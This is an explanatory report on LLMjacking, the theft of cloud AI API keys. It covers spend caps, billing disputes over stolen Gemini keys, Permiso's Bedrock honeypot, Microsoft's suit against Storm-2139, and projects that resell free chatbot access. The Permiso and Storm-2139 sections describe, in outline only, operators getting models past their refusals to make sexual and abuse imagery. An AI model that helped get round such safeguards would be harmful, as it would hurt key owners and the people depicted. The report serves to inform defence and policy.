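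Google Cloud extended spend caps beyond the Gemini API in a public preview announced in July 2026 (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). The caps became generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Heaton reports that AWS introduced its own spend limits in September, but so far only for a limited number of customers.

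| Cap | Who sets the amount | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini account cap | Google, by payment history | Gemini in every project on the billing account |
| Gemini project cap | the customer | Gemini in one project |
| Google Cloud spend cap | the customer | one of four eligible services in one project |
| AWS spend limit | the customer, from $20 or AWS's estimate of likely spending, whichever is higher | all resources in one project |

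Each Google Cloud spend cap covers one service in one project, so an intruder who can enable Gemini in another project escapes it. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* also warns that a cap the customer lifts by hand won't trigger again that month unless the customer raises the amount. A company that lifts the cap to restore its product before revoking the stolen key therefore loses the cap's protection for the rest of the month.

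AWS's spending limits suit slow overspending better than theft. The strictest of its optional early controls pauses the most expensive resources about four days before AWS expects the project to reach its limit, but a theft can be over in eight hours. On Bedrock, that control deletes provisioned throughput (capacity reserved in advance), whereas LLMjackers usually run up charges by the token. The limit itself should still stop them, because AWS pauses the whole project when spending reaches it.

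Under threshold billing, Google automatically takes a payment when a customer's unpaid balance passes a set amount, which may happen several times a month (Google Cloud, *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*). The service keeps running, so the threshold does not add another cap. On 17 November 2026, *Google Cloud Is Moving Accounts To Threshold Billing* (Lane, 2026) reported an email from Google announcing the move for Lane's account, but one email doesn't establish how many other accounts are moving. An unexpected card payment might alert a victim sooner, but payments also count toward the next Gemini tier, so early charges could help raise the account cap during a theft.

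Any cap that stops a thief can also stop the owner's product. If a thief uses up Google's account cap, Gemini stops working in every project on that billing account until the first of the next month, unless Google grants a higher limit. A customer who lifts a Google Cloud spend cap may wait up to an hour for full service to return. At AWS, a project that stays paused for 90 days loses its data permanently.

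Heaton advises companies to cap prototypes and internal tools and to keep them in separate projects, so that reaching a cap doesn't take down a live product. For a live shop on its busiest day, Heaton prefers an alert to a cap, provided the alert reaches several people outside office hours, with named people authorized to act on it.

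## Who should answer for misuse through a stolen key?

LLMjacking runs up a bill and, in many cases, produces content that the provider's rules forbid. The same person need not be responsible for both. A customer who left a key on a web page may owe part of the bill, but played no part in making the images or chats that a stranger generated with the key.

### Shared responsibility and its critics

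Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider secures its platform, and customers secure what they build on it, including their keys. On this view, the customer pays for the thief's usage, because the provider fulfilled requests made with a valid key and only the customer could have kept that key secret.

One such contract appears in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed against a group of alleged key thieves. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, the customer controls its end users' access and is "responsible for any use of the Products" that breaks the terms. A victim could still argue that a thief is not one of its end users.

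Victims reply that the provider sets the defaults, including which services a new key can reach and whether spending is capped, and that it can see a sudden jump in usage before the customer can. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes developers calling for basic guardrails against "catastrophic usage anomalies". Two victims' bills from 2026 are relevant to these arguments, though both are known mainly from the victims' own accounts.

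### An $82,314 bill in Mexico

In February 2026, a developer at a three-person startup in Mexico wrote on Reddit that someone had used a stolen key to run up $82,314.44 in Gemini charges within 48 hours. The company usually paid $180 a month. The developer said a Google representative cited shared responsibility and said Google had to charge for the usage. The developer replied that paying even a third of the bill would bankrupt the company, according to Briefly's *Dev stunned by 82k Gemini API key bill after theft*. On 5 March, Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reported that the team had asked for relief and received no adjustment. No later outcome appears to be public.

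Google's position depends on how the thief got the key, which the coverage leaves unclear. The heise online article *Google's unprotected API keys a security and cost risk* presents the bill as an example of Google's flaw with public keys, but the developer's reported account doesn't establish that the stolen key was an old Maps or Firebase key. The team bears some of the blame if it leaked a key it had created for Gemini.

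It is harder to blame the team for the size of the bill, because Google did not announce its Gemini spend caps until the following month. If the thief spent at an even rate, the company's usual monthly amount was used up about every six minutes. A cap at ten times that amount would have stopped the theft after roughly an hour, plus a few minutes' delay, and left a bill of about $2,100.

### The tire shop's Maps key

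The Brazilian case is much better documented, because the victim published an analysis of Google's usage records. In the forum thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a customer named Lúcio describes the website of a family tire shop, which normally cost about $44 a month. Lúcio had created an unrestricted key for Google Maps in 2021. On 27 December 2025, Lúcio enabled Gemini through AI Studio to build a small app for classifying tires, which also gave the old key access to Gemini. Google had by then accepted Truffle Security's report of this flaw as a bug.

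Someone tried the key with one call a day on 8 and 9 June 2026. On 10 June, an attacker made about 594,000 Gemini calls in two hours, most of them in the first hour. Google charged the family's card four times in 31 minutes, for a total of R$37,000 (about $7,500). Another charge failed because the card had reached its limit, and a further $6,500 was still pending when Lúcio first wrote. Nine days after the attack, Google began rejecting unrestricted keys on Gemini.

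The shared responsibility model fits this case badly. Google had told developers that Maps keys were not secrets, so publishing one was not careless. By June the flaw had been public for almost four months, but a tire shop is unlikely to follow security research.

Lúcio's claim that Google offered no hard limit is weaker, because customers had been able to set a project cap since the spring. If every call cost the same, the first hour cost about $12,000, and a project cap would have let through about $2,000 during its ten-minute delay. Lúcio's posts do not explain why Google's own account cap failed to stop the charges. The payments may have raised that cap, as they did for Davies.

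### Refunds

Lúcio asked for a cash refund and spoke to three support agents within five days. The first could not yet see the charges in the billing data. The third filed a new adjustment request, which Lúcio took as a sign that the earlier escalations had achieved nothing. No one in the thread confirms a refund. Lúcio also complains that Google pays some refunds as cloud credits, which the shop would need about five years to use, while the unpaid card balance collects interest.

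Other customers describe mixed results. The founder of an education startup in India writes that Google cut a bill of about $80,000 by 75 percent, leaving $20,000 that the company could not afford. Another customer had waited more than a month for $13,000. In *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer whose own app had exposed a Gemini key asks for a credit anyway, noting that Google's staff had helped in similar cases.

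These accounts come from people pressing their claims in public, and anyone who got a quick refund has less reason to post. They still suggest that Google sometimes reduces a customer's bill. None of the posts mentions a rule that would let victims predict what they will get back.

The cases support dividing the loss according to who controlled the risk. Google changed what an existing public key could do, so it has the weaker claim to the tire shop's money. A customer who leaks a key made for Gemini has less reason to dispute the charges, at least up to the point where a sensible default cap would have stopped the spending.

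### A role-play service on a hijacked account

Responsibility for content is harder to assign, partly because victims often have no record of what thieves generated. The security company Permiso investigated several thefts of Bedrock access in 2024, and none of the affected clients had logged prompts and answers. Its researchers therefore built a honeypot with logging switched on and described it in *When AI Gets Hijacked*.

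On 25 June 2024, Permiso put a working AWS key on GitHub. Attackers tried to use it within minutes, and AWS warned Permiso about the exposure the same day. Permiso left the key active. Over the next six weeks, visitors from twelve networks tried to use Bedrock. On 5 August, one of them began sending thousands of requests. AWS blocked the abuse about 35 hours later, 42 days after the first malicious use.

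More than 75,000 requests succeeded over two days. They came from a role-play chat service whose operator used common methods to get the models to produce material they would normally refuse. Almost all the conversations were sexual, and a small share involved the sexual exploitation of children. Permiso's bill for the experiment was $3,500, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

Permiso never identified the operator. It suspected a link to Chub AI, a role-play site, because almost every character name it looked up from the logs also appeared there. Permiso called the match compelling but circumstantial. Chub's users can create and share characters, so someone could have copied them into another service. Chub told Krebs that it runs its own models on its own infrastructure.

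AWS told Krebs that its services were "operating securely, as designed" and that customers did not need to do anything. It said that Permiso's researchers had published a key on purpose, ignored its warning and put no customer at risk. Those are fair points about the experiment, but Permiso was copying what had already happened to its clients, whose keys had almost always leaked on GitHub. AWS had attached its quarantine policy to the key on 1 August, four days before the surge, but the policy did not yet cover Bedrock, so it did not stop the abuse.

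Anthropic, whose Claude models the attackers used most, addressed the models' output. It told Permiso that it knew of the attackers' methods and was working to block them. It told Krebs that it uses advice from the child safety organization Thorn on signs of grooming to improve its filters and test future models. AWS said the methods were not specific to its version of the models, which left Anthropic to block them.

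AWS could cut off the account and Anthropic could make the models harder to misuse, but the operator and the customers who asked for the material were most responsible. Neither Permiso nor Krebs reported any consequences for them.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued people it accused of misusing stolen keys. In late July 2024, it discovered someone using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate forbidden images. According to its complaint, the group it calls Storm-2139 had built an image tool that required no programming skill and an accompanying reverse proxy. Users generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

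On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The company relied on laws against computer intrusion, circumvention of copyright protection, trademark abuse and racketeering, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. The trademark claim rests partly on the images' metadata, which named Microsoft as the source.

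The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that after the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the defendants were and posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame one another.

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four developers, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two suspects in Illinois and Florida. It also dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but can refile them. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* calls the criminal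 investigations "pending", but Microsoft had described them only as potential.

No judgment or arrest in the case appears to be public. A July 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases, records only the seizure and the disruption of the group. Microsoft does list criminal results for other cases when it has them. After Microsoft acted against Fake ONNX, a seller of phishing kits, an Egyptian court sentenced members of that group to two to three years in prison. Arrests in Nigeria followed Microsoft's case against RaccoonO365, another phishing service.

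### What a civil suit can reach

A defendant abroad can ignore an American lawsuit, but the court can still rule. The same Virginia court did so in an earlier case, when it granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unnamed defendants (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021)). Microsoft argues that Virginia has authority over Storm-2139 partly because the group used a .org and a .net address, and companies in Virginia run both registries.

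Collecting money is less likely. Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumventing its access controls, which comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million on that claim alone. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a case about a network of hijacked devices, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the defendants would probably not comply with a judgment for damages. That finding helped Google because it is a reason to grant an injunction.

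An injunction works because it can bind American companies that the defendants depend on. In a Microsoft case about fraudulent code-signing certificates, described in Internet Cases' *Computer Crime*, a court ordered a domain registrar to bar access to a site. The operators may then rebuild. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports that a court ordered the Russian defendants and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees, but also that the operators had resumed some activity.

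Revoking the keys may have done more than the lawsuit to end the use of the accounts Storm-2139 had stolen. Microsoft says in its complaint that the misuse would have continued beyond September 2024, about three months before it sued, if it had not invalidated and replaced the customers' credentials. The suit targeted the group's website, tools and anonymity, and the group's reaction suggests that it worried some members. The suit did not end the trade, since services such as Jet Night were still selling stolen access in 2026.

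### The thief inherits the victim's approval

Azure OpenAI was a "Limited Access" service, open only to customers who met Microsoft's eligibility criteria. Storm-2139 did not have to meet the criteria because it used keys stolen from approved customers, and Microsoft's systems treated its requests as coming from those customers.

Bedrock had a lighter check, and Permiso watched attackers pass it. Before using some models, a customer had to submit a form with its organization's name, website and reason for wanting access. Attackers reused the victim's form if there was one and otherwise submitted their own. One attacker often entered the same Brazilian web address as the company's site. AWS then applied the form to every model requested through the account.

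Bans can also punish the victim of a stolen key. Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for harmful content and suspicious patterns of use, and employees may review what it flags. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. The customer can lose access if the abuse is severe or repeated. For a customer whose key was stolen, the email may be a useful warning, but a suspension shuts down the customer's product while the thief moves on to another key.

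Some customers' keys are more useful to a thief than others. Microsoft gives only approved customers full control over content filters. It also lets some customers turn off abuse monitoring, in which case it stores no prompts or answers. A thief with such a customer's key might face weaker filters and leave less evidence, although Microsoft does not allege that Storm-2139 had such a key.

Stricter checks on new customers would not solve misuse through stolen keys, since the victims of theft are real customers who would pass them. Those checks address fraudulent sign-ups. In the code-signing case, for example, Microsoft alleges that two defendants created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get certificates. To stop thieves, a provider has to compare how each key is used after approval with what that customer normally does.

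### Unauthorized access without stolen paid keys

Some people get free use of models without stealing a paid key. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API for other programs. One project they cite turns the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a backend for writing code. The 513 projects, 93 percent of which were created in 2026, drew on 64 services.

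The study excluded access that relied solely on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so the access it examined differs from most LLMjacking. An operator may use legitimate free accounts, anonymous sessions or accounts accessed without permission. About 19 percent of the routes to a model could choose among or rotate through several accounts, which lets an operator spread requests over many free allowances.

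Terms of service have not prevented this. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices the researchers examined, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution. The researchers counted code projects, not requests, so the study does not measure how much free access people take. The count also does not show how abusive each project is, because a program that one person runs at home counts the same as a public service.

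When misuse comes through an anonymous free session, the provider usually bears the cost, so there is no customer's bill to argue over. Finding the user is no easier than with a stolen key, and the provider may have nobody to contact, whereas with a stolen key it can at least contact the victim and revoke the key.
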